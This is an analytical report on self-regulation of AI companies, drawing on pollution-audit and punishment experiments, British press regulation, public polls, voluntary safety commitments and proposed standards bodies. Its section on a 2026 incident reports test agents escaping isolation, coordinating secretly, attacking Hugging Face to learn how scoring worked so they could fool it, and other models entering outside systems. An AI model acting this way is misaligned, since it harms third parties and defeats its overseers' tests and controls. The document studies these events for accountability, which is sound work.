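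The dirtiest plants made nearly all the improvement, probably because of how the regulator punished violations. When a reading was more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's power in over 70% of cases. For readings up to one and a half times the limit, it did so in fewer than 10%. Plants seem to have cleaned up only where an honest report was likely to bring a serious penalty. A self-regulatory body with honest inspectors but weak sanctions might therefore get accurate reports without changing how firms behave.

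### Four changes at once

The experiment changed four things at once: plants stopped paying their auditors, they lost the power to choose them, someone began checking the auditors' work, and the average fee nearly doubled. The sample was too small to test each change separately, so the results do not show that inspectors become honest just because the firm stops paying them. Duflo and colleagues doubt that some of the changes would work alone. If plants could still choose among auditors paid from a pool, they would look for lenient ones. If auditors earned more but nobody checked them, they could keep the extra money or pass some of it back to the plant.

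Some weaker evidence suggests that checking the auditors mattered. When the accuracy bonus began, the pollution that auditors reported rose abruptly at plants under the new rules, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, with no similar rise at the other plants. After the colleges unexpectedly re-checked one of an auditor's clients, that auditor also became more accurate at plants under the old rules. The pooled fund that some people have proposed for AI assessments would copy only part of the Gujarat reform unless someone also assigned and checked the assessors.

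The audits were compulsory, an advantage that a voluntary scheme would lack. Even so, about three in ten plants filed no report in a typical year, and the new rules did not significantly change that share. The researchers roughly estimated the benefits at $7,300 per plant and the costs at $1,300, but they followed the plants for only two years. They warn that the people re-checking the readings might eventually collude with the auditors.

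### Players who chose to face penalties

Gujarat's factories had no choice about the new rules, but firms usually choose whether to join a self-regulatory body. In a laboratory experiment published in 2006, Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach tested whether people would voluntarily join a group that could penalize them. The 84 players, in sets of 12, played 30 rounds for money. In each round, every player chose between a group that allowed penalties and one that did not, then received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into the group's shared project. The experimenters multiplied the tokens in the project by 1.6 and divided them equally among the group's members.

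If all 12 players joined the same group and contributed all 20 of their tokens, each would get 32 back. But a player who kept all 20 while the other 11 contributed everything would finish with about 49. In the group with penalties, members could see what everyone had contributed and pay one token either to take three from another member or to give another member one.

Only 37% of players chose the group with penalties in the first round. They contributed about 13 tokens each, compared with 7 in the group without penalties, but at first they earned less because they punished one another so much. From about the fifth round, generous contributors in the group with penalties earned more than free riders in the other group, where cooperation was collapsing. By the last round, 93% of players had chosen penalties, and they contributed an average of 19 of their 20 tokens. About 80% of players who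 switched to the group with penalties contributed more as soon as they arrived, and 27% went from contributing nothing to contributing everything.

Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023), in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, repeated the experiment with 1,008 players in seven European cities and got the same main results in five. In Oxford and Warsaw, the group with penalties did not earn significantly more than the other group, and in Oxford only 64% of players ended up in it. More than half the players in every city chose penalties in the first round, so the early reluctance seen in the original experiment did not reappear.

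### Why large rivals may behave differently

The players in these experiments were laboratory volunteers, typically students, who earned about as much as they would for a few hours' work. They were anonymous, and the experimenters shuffled the order in which players appeared, so nobody could take revenge on a particular person in a later round. A company that votes to punish a competitor, however, has to deal with that competitor for years and may be risking a lot of money.

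The game also leaves out two of the hardest problems for an industry body. Players could see exactly what everyone had contributed, but newspapers hid phone hacking from the Press Complaints Commission. Players who stayed out of a group also got nothing from its project, while chemical firms outside Responsible Care seem to have benefited from calmer investors too. If outsiders in the game had received a share, fewer of them might have moved into the group.

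A body funded by a levy is more like another laboratory game, in which players pay in advance into a fund for punishing free riders. The fund became established only if it also punished players who contributed to the shared project but not to the fund. The British press bodies had no penalty for publishers that stopped paying.

Rivalry can also change what people use penalties for. Paál and Bereczkei (2015), in *Punishment as a Means of Competition*, had 80 people play a strongly competitive version of the game. Contributions fell steadily even though players could punish one another, and players who contributed little did not receive significantly more punishment. People used penalties mainly to improve their own rank. This experiment is small and as artificial as Gürerk's, but a handful of AI companies competing for the same customers may have more in common with its players than with Gürerk's.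 Neither experiment is strong evidence of how such companies would treat one another.

### Polls on British press regulators

Surveys measure credibility more directly, but the answers depend heavily on the question. Three polls from around the time of Leveson's report in November 2012 seemed to contradict one another. The table draws on reports in Press Gazette.

| Who commissioned or published it | Adults polled | Choice or question | Result |
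|---|---|---|---|
| Media Standards Trust, a charity that wanted stronger regulation | 3,620 | "Independent body, established by law", or a new self-regulator | 79% to 9% |
| Free Speech Network, a group backed by publishers | 1,000 | Whether to have "new laws and regulations" against illegal behaviour such as hacking | 24% wanted them |
| A newspaper | 1,608 | Self-regulation under binding contracts, or a body set up by Parliament | 42% to 24% |

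The results are less contradictory than they look. Hacking was already illegal, so someone could oppose new laws against it and still want a stronger regulator. The newspaper's poll described self-regulation in one of its stricter forms. According to Press Gazette, the newspaper also left out a finding that only 1% of people trusted newspapers "a lot" to set up a fair system. It did report that 36% thought media groups could not be trusted to set up their own, which suggests that many people's views fell between strong trust and distrust.

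Campaigners for stricter regulation have used slanted questions too. According to The Independent's *Ipso*, 66% of respondents to a 2015 YouGov poll for Hacked Off said they had little or no confidence in a regulator that did not meet Leveson's terms. Press Gazette noted that in another Hacked Off poll, of 1,629 adults, the question about IPSO began by explaining that Leveson had recommended an independent check on any press self-regulator. So respondents heard the main argument against IPSO just before giving their opinion of it.

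Few people know much about press regulators, so pollsters have to explain something about them. In a YouGov poll described in the Press Recognition Panel's *Majority of UK public back independent press regulation* (2025), only 20% were confident they would know where to complain about an unfair or inaccurate story. Most of the others probably could not have named IPSO. If such people say they distrust the regulator, they may be giving their opinion of newspapers.

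In the same poll, which the Panel commissioned, 54% wanted a regulator independent of both government and the press, 22% wanted a statutory one and 3% wanted one run by the industry. The Panel gives IPSO as an example of an industry-run body and interprets the result as overwhelming opposition to such bodies. But IPSO has "Independent" in its name, so someone who approved of it could easily have chosen the independent regulator. The 3% figure is therefore a poor measure of IPSO's support, although it shows that few people like the idea of an industry running its own regulator. Inforrm's *YouGov Poll* (2016), a post on a media law blog, reports similar results from a 2016 YouGov poll for Impress, in which 3% wanted a regulator set up by newspapers and only 8% wanted one set up by the government.

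The Panel's poll followed a television drama about phone hacking. Inforrm (2025) reports that 42% of respondents thought unethical newsgathering had become more common. Few people can see how reporters get their stories, so the drama may have influenced this answer more than any change in newspapers' conduct did.

During the dispute over section 40, the News Media Association, which represents publishers, commissioned a YouGov poll of 1,632 adults on who should fund the press regulator. City A.M.'s *That don’t impress me much* reports that 49% thought the industry should fund it, 25% preferred general taxation and 4% preferred a wealthy individual or trust, as at Impress. Each side polled the public on the weakest part of its opponents' arrangement. Taken together, the polls suggest that many people want newspapers to pay for a regulator they do not control, which is close to what Leveson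 proposed.

### Polls on AI companies

Americans also doubt that AI companies will police themselves, though there is no working industry body yet for the public to judge. In August 2023, 82% of voters in a YouGov poll said they did not trust technology executives to regulate themselves. The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, sponsored the poll, and the campaign group Public Citizen was still circulating the result in its *AI Polling Memo* (2026).

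Quinnipiac University, which has less of a stake in the result, polled 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September 2026 and found that 74% did not trust the leaders of AI companies, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). The interviews ended two days before President Trump announced the companies' voluntary safety accord, so the poll could not measure whether the accord reassured anyone.

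People who distrust companies may also distrust the government. In February 2026, the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 adults and found that 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that 67% lacked confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* describes a survey from about the same time in which 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI. People can reasonably want more regulation while doubting that the current government would do it well. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans about the government's ability to regulate AI.

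Polls by Pew and Quinnipiac can't show whether distrust rose after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, because they asked about different things. Pew's figure of 59% in February measures distrust of companies, while Quinnipiac's 74% in September measures distrust of their leaders. Gallup (2026) repeats the same question, and found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. But that question covers every business that uses AI, so the result is weak evidence about trust in the companies that build the most advanced models.

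The answers a survey offers affect its results as much for AI as for newspapers. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reports that 74% of voters in a Harvard CAPS/Harris poll wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people the same month to pick the three entities they most trusted to regulate AI, and only 33% chose a new federal agency. Navigator, a polling project aligned with Democrats, found that 48% picked independent experts from outside government and the industry, 21% picked AI companies and 17% trusted nobody on the list. Independent experts are an easy choice when the question doesn't say who would appoint and pay them, the details that mattered most in the disputes over the British press bodies.

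Public distrust also puts little pressure on legislators unless voters care about the issue. When a member of the House of Lords asked about the Press Recognition Panel's poll, the British government replied that it had "noted" the publication, according to Parallel Parliament's *Press* (2025). American politicians may find AI harder to ignore. Navigator found that the share of Americans who put AI among their top five priorities for the president and Congress rose from 7% in December 2025 to 21% in October 2026, though 61% chose inflation and the cost of living.

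## How AI companies have kept their voluntary safety commitments

AI companies have been making public safety promises since 2023, long enough for outsiders to check whether they kept them. That July, seven companies including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made eight commitments to the White House on testing, security and openness. Eight more companies joined in September and Apple in July 2024. They all intended to keep the commitments until laws on the same issues came into force. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangers a company will test its models for and what it will do if it finds them. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they set themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI had already published such frameworks.

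### Thirty yes-or-no questions

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the 16 companies that signed the White House commitments on what each had published by the end of 2024. They used the wording of the eight commitments to write 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the company had a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers separately scored every company on every question. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

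OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points, and Apple lowest, with four. The average score was 53%. Companies scored lowest on protecting their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards. Eleven companies scored zero on this commitment and none scored more than two thirds, for an average of 17%. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, but the individual scores it reports are too low to produce it.) Half the companies also scored zero on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, although such a scheme works only if people know about it.

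A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. Wang and colleagues counted only what companies published about themselves, and only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required them to publish anything. A company with excellent security might have kept quiet about it to avoid helping thieves. But each point on model weight security was earned by at least one company, so the others could probably have disclosed more without much danger.

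High scores can be just as misleading. The companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated sound and images, partly because half of them made no models that produce either and so got full marks. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse material. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step because the commitment was too vague to support a stricter test.

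The scores also can't show whether the promises changed what companies did. All 16 companies described their models' capabilities, which they would have done anyway to sell the models. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 45% for those that signed in September. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the scores mostly reflect differences that existed before anyone signed.

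### Grades from a campaign group

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more than companies' promises. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. Seven experts graded the companies in six areas, using 37 indicators. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, while xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral failed.

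The table shows how the six companies that signed the White House accord in September 2026 had done in both assessments.

| Company | 2023 White House commitments, score at the end of 2024 | Safety index grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | C+ |
| Google | 77% | C (for Google DeepMind) |
| Meta | 67% | D+ |
| Nvidia | 50% | Not graded |
| xAI | Did not sign | F |

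The two assessments rank the companies in nearly the same order, but both depend heavily on what companies disclose, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. The institute sent each company a questionnaire about matters the company had not made public, such as protection for whistleblowers. The five companies that replied have the five highest overall scores. This may be because careful companies are more open, or because companies earn better grades by explaining themselves.

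Some of the indicators also reflect the institute's views. They include whether a company answered the institute's questionnaire and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement the institute organised against building superintelligence. The experts could weigh the evidence as they liked, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much they disagreed.

OpenAI led the index's section on risk assessment, partly because it worked with a range of outside testers. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) covered the index on 7 July, the day OpenAI began the tests in which its agents broke into another company. The experts could not have foreseen the break-in, but it shows that a good grade for testing a model's dangers is little evidence that the company can run the tests safely.

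### The promise to pause

Anthropic made the best-known promise to stop if development became too dangerous. Under its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, it would pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind, whatever its rivals did. In February 2026, it adopted a new version of the policy without this unilateral commitment.

Anthropic cited competition as the reason for the change. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and adds regular public reports on risk. Anthropic would still delay development, according to Time magazine, if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe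 was significant, but Anthropic itself decides whether those conditions hold.

An example with invented figures shows why the argument is more than an excuse. Suppose that pausing alone for a year would cost a company $10 billion and reduce danger by an amount it values at $1 billion. If its rivals paused too, the cost would fall to $2 billion and the company would value the reduction in danger at $5 billion. It would lose $9 billion overall by pausing alone but gain $3 billion from a joint pause, so it can sincerely want a pause and still refuse to go first.

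A company with no interest in safety would also promise to stop if its rivals did, because the promise requires nothing of it until they agree. A unilateral commitment is more informative because only a company that cared about the danger, or about its reputation for caring, would risk the $9 billion. When Anthropic gave up its unilateral commitment, it lost a way to distinguish itself from less careful companies.

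Several AI companies have retreated from their voluntary safety commitments. OpenAI said in 2025 that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. The Future of Life Institute found that Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped their pledges to pause, and its reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost". Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of a joint pause, and the head of Google DeepMind has said he would support one. The pause would start only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on terms that everyone could check. Nobody has defined what would trigger the pause, what would end it or who would decide.

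DuPont's promise to stop making CFCs, described earlier, suggested to governments that a ban was affordable. Anthropic's retreat suggests that even a company that wants to pause would lose too much by doing it alone. This supports a law that also binds its rivals, rather than reliance on more voluntary promises.

Companies have kept some promises despite competition. Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract after refusing to let the military use its model without restrictions, over concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. A refusal that costs a company money is better evidence of commitment than a policy document. But a company may not know whether its customers are respecting its limits. When journalists asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the company's possible role in an American strike on Iran that reportedly killed around 120 children, he admitted that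 he did not know how the military had used the system. He still maintained that the use had not crossed the company's red lines, because a human had made the final decision.

In November 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web, the signatories objected that Anthropic was racing to build self-improving AI while warning against it, and the organisers also cited Anthropic's abandoned commitment to pause. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, and the center counted more than 1,000 within a week.

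The number of signatures shows that many people shared the complaint, but it is not evidence of how safe Anthropic's models are. Anthropic also had the highest grade in the institute's index. It had promised more than most of its rivals, so critics could point to a specific promise it had abandoned. Outsiders use this kind of scrutiny to hold companies to their word, but if companies that promise little escape it, others will learn to make fewer commitments.

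### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, could exploit software flaws. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, even though agents recognised that this was outside their assigned task.

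The incident was a hard test of OpenAI's credibility because it happened during a safety evaluation, and the company had just received a good grade for its safety evaluations. It also harmed another company, which noticed the attack and cut off the agents' access. OpenAI disclosed what had happened and called it a "warning shot". OpenAI deserves some credit for the disclosure, but a cover-up would have been risky because the victim had its own evidence.

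OpenAI initially said that the agents had broken in to steal the test answers, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Outside investigators later concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how OpenAI scored the test, so that they could fool the scoring system. This is more worrying because an agent that can fool a scoring system could pass other tests too. OpenAI's first account was probably an honest mistake, since it was still investigating and the outside investigators also revised their findings as they got more data.

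Other companies had similar problems. Mascellino (2026) writes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic reported four cases in which its models got into outside systems without permission, and that Meta also disclosed a testing incident. By August, members of Congress were demanding urgent action, according to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #79*.

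### An investigation by invitation

OpenAI let outsiders examine the incident. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its own staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes both the findings and the terms of access, which makes it unusually useful for judging how much scrutiny a company will allow.

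The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI and started with about 285 records of agents' actions and reasoning. When they pointed out gaps in the evidence, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more evidence. In total, they spent six days there, received about 1,300 records and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. The Press Complaints Commission, by contrast, investigated phone hacking mainly by exchanging letters with an editor.

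But OpenAI kept control over much of what mattered:

- It set the dates under investigation, 26 June to 13 July. Agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May, and they continued to break into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, but METR did not examine either.
- METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, one of them at OpenAI's request. They excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards had been adequate, how far the security breach had spread, and whether the company's own investigation and planned remedies were any good.
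- The investigators could request data from OpenAI's systems but could not search the systems directly. They also had no access to the model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack, which OpenAI had deactivated.
- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report except the general scope and terms of the work.

To guard against misleading cuts, METR confirmed at the front of its report that OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond the cuts noted in the text. This is a good arrangement because an outsider can object publicly to a cut without revealing what the company removed. However, it worked only because METR was willing to object, and readers had to trust that it would.

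The agreed questions were mostly about the agents, so METR could explain how the agents had cooperated and what they were trying to do. The excluded questions matter more for OpenAI's credibility. They were mostly about the company itself, so METR could not say whether OpenAI had been careless.

METR took no fee, which avoids the problem of an auditor depending on a client's money. It did accept free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at roughly $400,000, to analyse the records. There were too many records for three people to read, so METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also supplied about 5% of the agents in the attack. The model made errors and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was studying. METR found no sign that the model had lied but could not rule this out.

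Investigators who take no fee still face a subtler pressure. METR acknowledged that it depends on good relationships with AI companies and worried that a harsh report might discourage them from inviting outsiders again. This worry affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stood by its conclusions. METR disclosed the worry itself, so readers can allow for it, whereas an independent member of the Press Complaints Commission had a similar fear of alienating newspapers that became public only because of the Leveson Inquiry. The pressure will last as long as investigators need an invitation. American air-accident investigators do not need one, because the law gives them the power to examine a crash without the airline's consent.

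After the incident, METR called for companies to log misbehaviour by their agents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the most serious cases, or at least review the company's own investigation, according to The Decoder. This would be an improvement if companies agreed in advance which incidents qualify. Otherwise each company will decide whether to allow outside scrutiny after an incident, when it already knows how embarrassing the findings may be.

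### Warnings and lawsuits

On 29 September 2026, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Duball explains that the newspaper had seen company emails in which executives called for faster testing, and that the tests lacked appropriate security checks. Basu (2026) recounts in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the story came out while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was speaking at a conference where the company was launching new products.

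These warnings matter because they concern choices the company made before the break-in, which METR had not examined. They also resemble the complaints at Peach Bottom, which contract engineers made to the utility before anyone told the regulator. A score based on a company's own publications would not have reflected them. Newspaper reports of a few emails may leave out the executives' reasons, but OpenAI could publish the rest of the emails if they put its decisions in a better light.

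Lawyers may now learn more about the break-in through two lawsuits. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and the law firm Gerstein Harrow filed a class action in San Francisco, alleging that the break-in violated California's computer fraud law. They argue that OpenAI cannot excuse itself by saying that the agents acted on their own. The state of California also sued on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times.

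The claims in both cases are still allegations, but a court can order a company to hand over documents and make its executives testify under oath. It can also decide whether OpenAI's precautions were adequate, which METR's investigation did not cover. But lawsuits are slow, and OpenAI could settle before much evidence becomes public, as the publisher of the News of the World did with some early hacking victims.

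### What METR found at Anthropic

In October 2026, METR reviewed a risk report in which Anthropic argued that, as of July, the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing aims of their own was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one, rather than because of the company's safeguards or training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

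This is a much weaker endorsement than agreement on "low risk" suggests. If safety depends on what the models cannot yet do, it will not last as they improve. Anthropic had once promised to pause when its safeguards fell behind, which would have obliged it to take the criticism very seriously, but it had dropped that promise eight months earlier.

METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which made it think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is direct evidence that scores based on disclosure can be too generous as well as too harsh. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold the examples, since knowing what its monitors miss could help people evade them. It also let METR see them and publish an unfavourable verdict, which is more than most companies in this history have done. But the public learned about the weakness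 only because METR chose to mention it.

### The Joint Commitment

On the same day as the New York Times story, six companies signed a new set of promises at the White House. The agreement has two names, the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" and the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities." President Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" for AI in general. The signatories were Google's Sundar Pichai, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, xAI's Elon Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. All the companies except xAI had also made the 2023 commitments.

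Mascellino describes four layers of checks for companies that train and release the most advanced models:

- The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. It watches for cybersecurity, biological and chemical dangers, and tries to ensure that models do not break into other systems.
- A separate team inside the company checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
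- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and ensures that the company acts on what they find.

This is an improvement on the 2023 commitments, which created no way of checking whether companies kept them. Each layer checks the one below, and a board committee that receives an auditor's warning will find it harder to claim ignorance later. If OpenAI had worked this way in the spring of 2026, its staff's warnings might have reached directors. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, which overlaps with the work of the planned standards body.

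The agreement still has some old flaws. Like the chemical industry's Responsible Care code, it lists management practices without specifying the results they must achieve. It sets no level of risk at which a company must stop training a model or withhold it. Wang and colleagues had recommended that future commitments be precise and publicly verifiable, for example through a report after six months. None of the four layers requires a company to publish its auditor's findings, so a researcher who scored this agreement could confirm that an auditor exists but might never learn whether the controls worked.

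The White House announced no way to enforce the agreement. Duball reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". He argued that outsiders would struggle to examine such complex models. METR's experience suggests otherwise, since three investigators learned a good deal in six days once OpenAI gave them the records. Trump also named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with misuse. He did not name the Federal Trade Commission, which could enforce some voluntary commitments without a new law because it can sue companies that deceive customers with promises they do not keep.

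Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers the agreement in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but notes that it leaves questions open. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only robust legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between companies would reduce the dangers. Amodei and Zuckerberg each called the agreement a start, but David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, which Basu interprets as treating the job as done.

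In the text, the companies accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations, but they gave no date or condition. Calcutt's ultimatum to British newspapers, by contrast, set an 18-month deadline and came with a detailed plan for what would follow. Without a deadline or a plan, the threat of regulation gives companies little reason to do more than the minimum.

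The government has since added some detail. A White House group called the Super Intelligence Force met for the first time in October. It commissioned a report on the risks of AI and asked one official, Emil Michael, to set up a way of reporting incidents, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). The end-of-December deadline for hiring outside auditors makes that promise easier to check, but the companies still choose their own auditors, which is one of the arrangements the Gujarat experiment replaced.

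### Laws that hold companies to their word

Some laws now turn a published safety framework from a voluntary commitment into a legal duty. The table compares the Joint Commitment with three of these laws.

| | Takes effect | Main duties | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Commitment | September 2026 | Four layers of checks | None announced |
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report serious incidents | $1 million per violation |
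| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report serious incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| European Union's AI Act, rules for the most capable general-purpose models | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Assess and reduce serious risks; report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

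California's approach is a modest version of Ayres and Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty if a company breaks its own rules, but no official has to approve those rules first. The state only needs to know whether companies did what they said they would, which doesn't require knowing more about AI than they do. The law also protects certain employees who report serious dangers, which matters because staff often know about a problem before outsiders do.

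The weakness is that a company can change its promise. The California law requires it to publish any significant change to its framework within 30 days and give its reasons, but it doesn't need permission. Under this law, Anthropic could therefore have dropped its commitment to pause by publishing the change and explaining why. Enforcement may also make frameworks vaguer, because a company is less likely to break a loosely worded commitment. The Future of Life Institute found that five leading companies published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, but that these sometimes lacked numerical limits, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions.

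The American penalties are also small for such large companies. Basu cites reports that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors in September 2026, which is 30,000 times a $1 million fine. The European fine grows with a company's income, so it is harder to dismiss as a business cost. Still, an American company might fear the fine less than an official finding that it had lied about safety, especially if it was about to sell shares or already faced lawsuits.

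The European law's record is too short to judge. Mistral, the leading European developer, came last in the index, which the institute presented as surprising for a region that leads in regulation. But the index's evidence ended two months before the European Commission could begin to impose fines, and Mistral had not answered the questionnaire. Its grade shows that the rules alone had not made the company open about safety, though enforcement might still do so.

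The US government also has powers that do not depend on companies' promises. In June 2026, Trump created a voluntary review of advanced models before their release, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. Later that month, the Commerce Department cited national security and used export controls to order Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model within days of its release. The order was far faster and harsher than anything the state laws allow, and it did not require proof that Anthropic had broken a commitment.

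Such a power may make companies more careful, as it does in models where a government can step in without passing a new law. But companies can't easily plan around decisions that officials make case by case, and the public can't tell whether officials are applying the same standard to everyone. The MONITOR Act, one of the three bills before Congress in December 2026, would replace these decisions with a licence that every advanced model needs before release. Hashim and colleagues note that, unlike earlier proposals in Congress, none of the three bills would override stronger state laws. If one passed in that form, companies could not use a weak federal standard to escape the promises that California already enforces.

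## The plan for an AI industry standards body

For most of 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic called for some form of federal oversight, and Google wanted a supervised body like FINRA, the stockbrokers' regulator. After a White House order to create such a body stalled, their plan no longer included a supervisor. FINRA gets most of its powers from its supervisor, so the companies' project, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would lack the source of those powers.

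### How the supervisor dropped out

The idea began in April with *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026), written by a law student. Thomas argued that competition puts careful AI companies at a disadvantage, because a company that spends longer on safety releases its models later and may lose customers and investors. Thomas wanted Congress to create a supervising agency and require the leading developers to join a self-regulatory body. The Frontier Model Forum, an existing industry group, would become that body.

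In June, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a plan for federal regulation. According to Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI published its plan on 2 June, the day after a White House executive order on advanced AI. The order gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for assessing models, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), but it did not require companies to do anything.

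Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) adopted the FINRA model, linking to Thomas's article, and called the proposed body a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO. Some of Google's precedents are weak. For example, the paper lists the American Medical Association as a body that writes binding rules under government supervision, but doctors do not have to join it, and state boards license them.

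Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, popularized the idea in July with an essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, that proposed an industry-funded standards body with federal oversight. He wanted it running "before year-end", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Kahn reports that Microsoft's chief executive endorsed the proposal and that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful. Even David Sacks, who usually opposes technology regulation, preferred it to direct government control.

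That same week, unnamed sources told Bloomberg that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan. The story, carried by Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, says the new regulator would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which also supervises FINRA. The sources could not say who would fund it or what tests it would require. The plan was partly meant to give companies more certainty, because the government had forced Anthropic to disable its newest models in June and had pressed OpenAI to change a model before release.

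By late August, officials had circulated a draft order for a self-regulatory body, according to two people who had seen it, but The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that the order had stalled. The companies were by then discussing a body of their own. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* revealed the talks on 13 September, the day after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. The AFP news agency's story in Digital Journal reported that OpenAI confirmed the work two days later and that the idea came from Hassabis's proposal.

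Almost everything else known about the September plan comes from unnamed people who spoke to The Information. They said the companies hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. 李's Chinese-language summary, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, adds that the White House had told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more. Unlike the British ministers who gave newspapers ultimatums, the White House attached no deadline or threat.

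### What the Frontier Model Forum lacks

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, and by April 2026 every leading developer except xAI belonged to it, according to Thomas. The Forum's listed activities include a fund for safety research, a system for sharing information between members, and working groups on biological, nuclear and cybersecurity dangers. It also publishes technical reports and has a working group on companies' safety frameworks. None of these activities involves judging whether a member has broken a rule.

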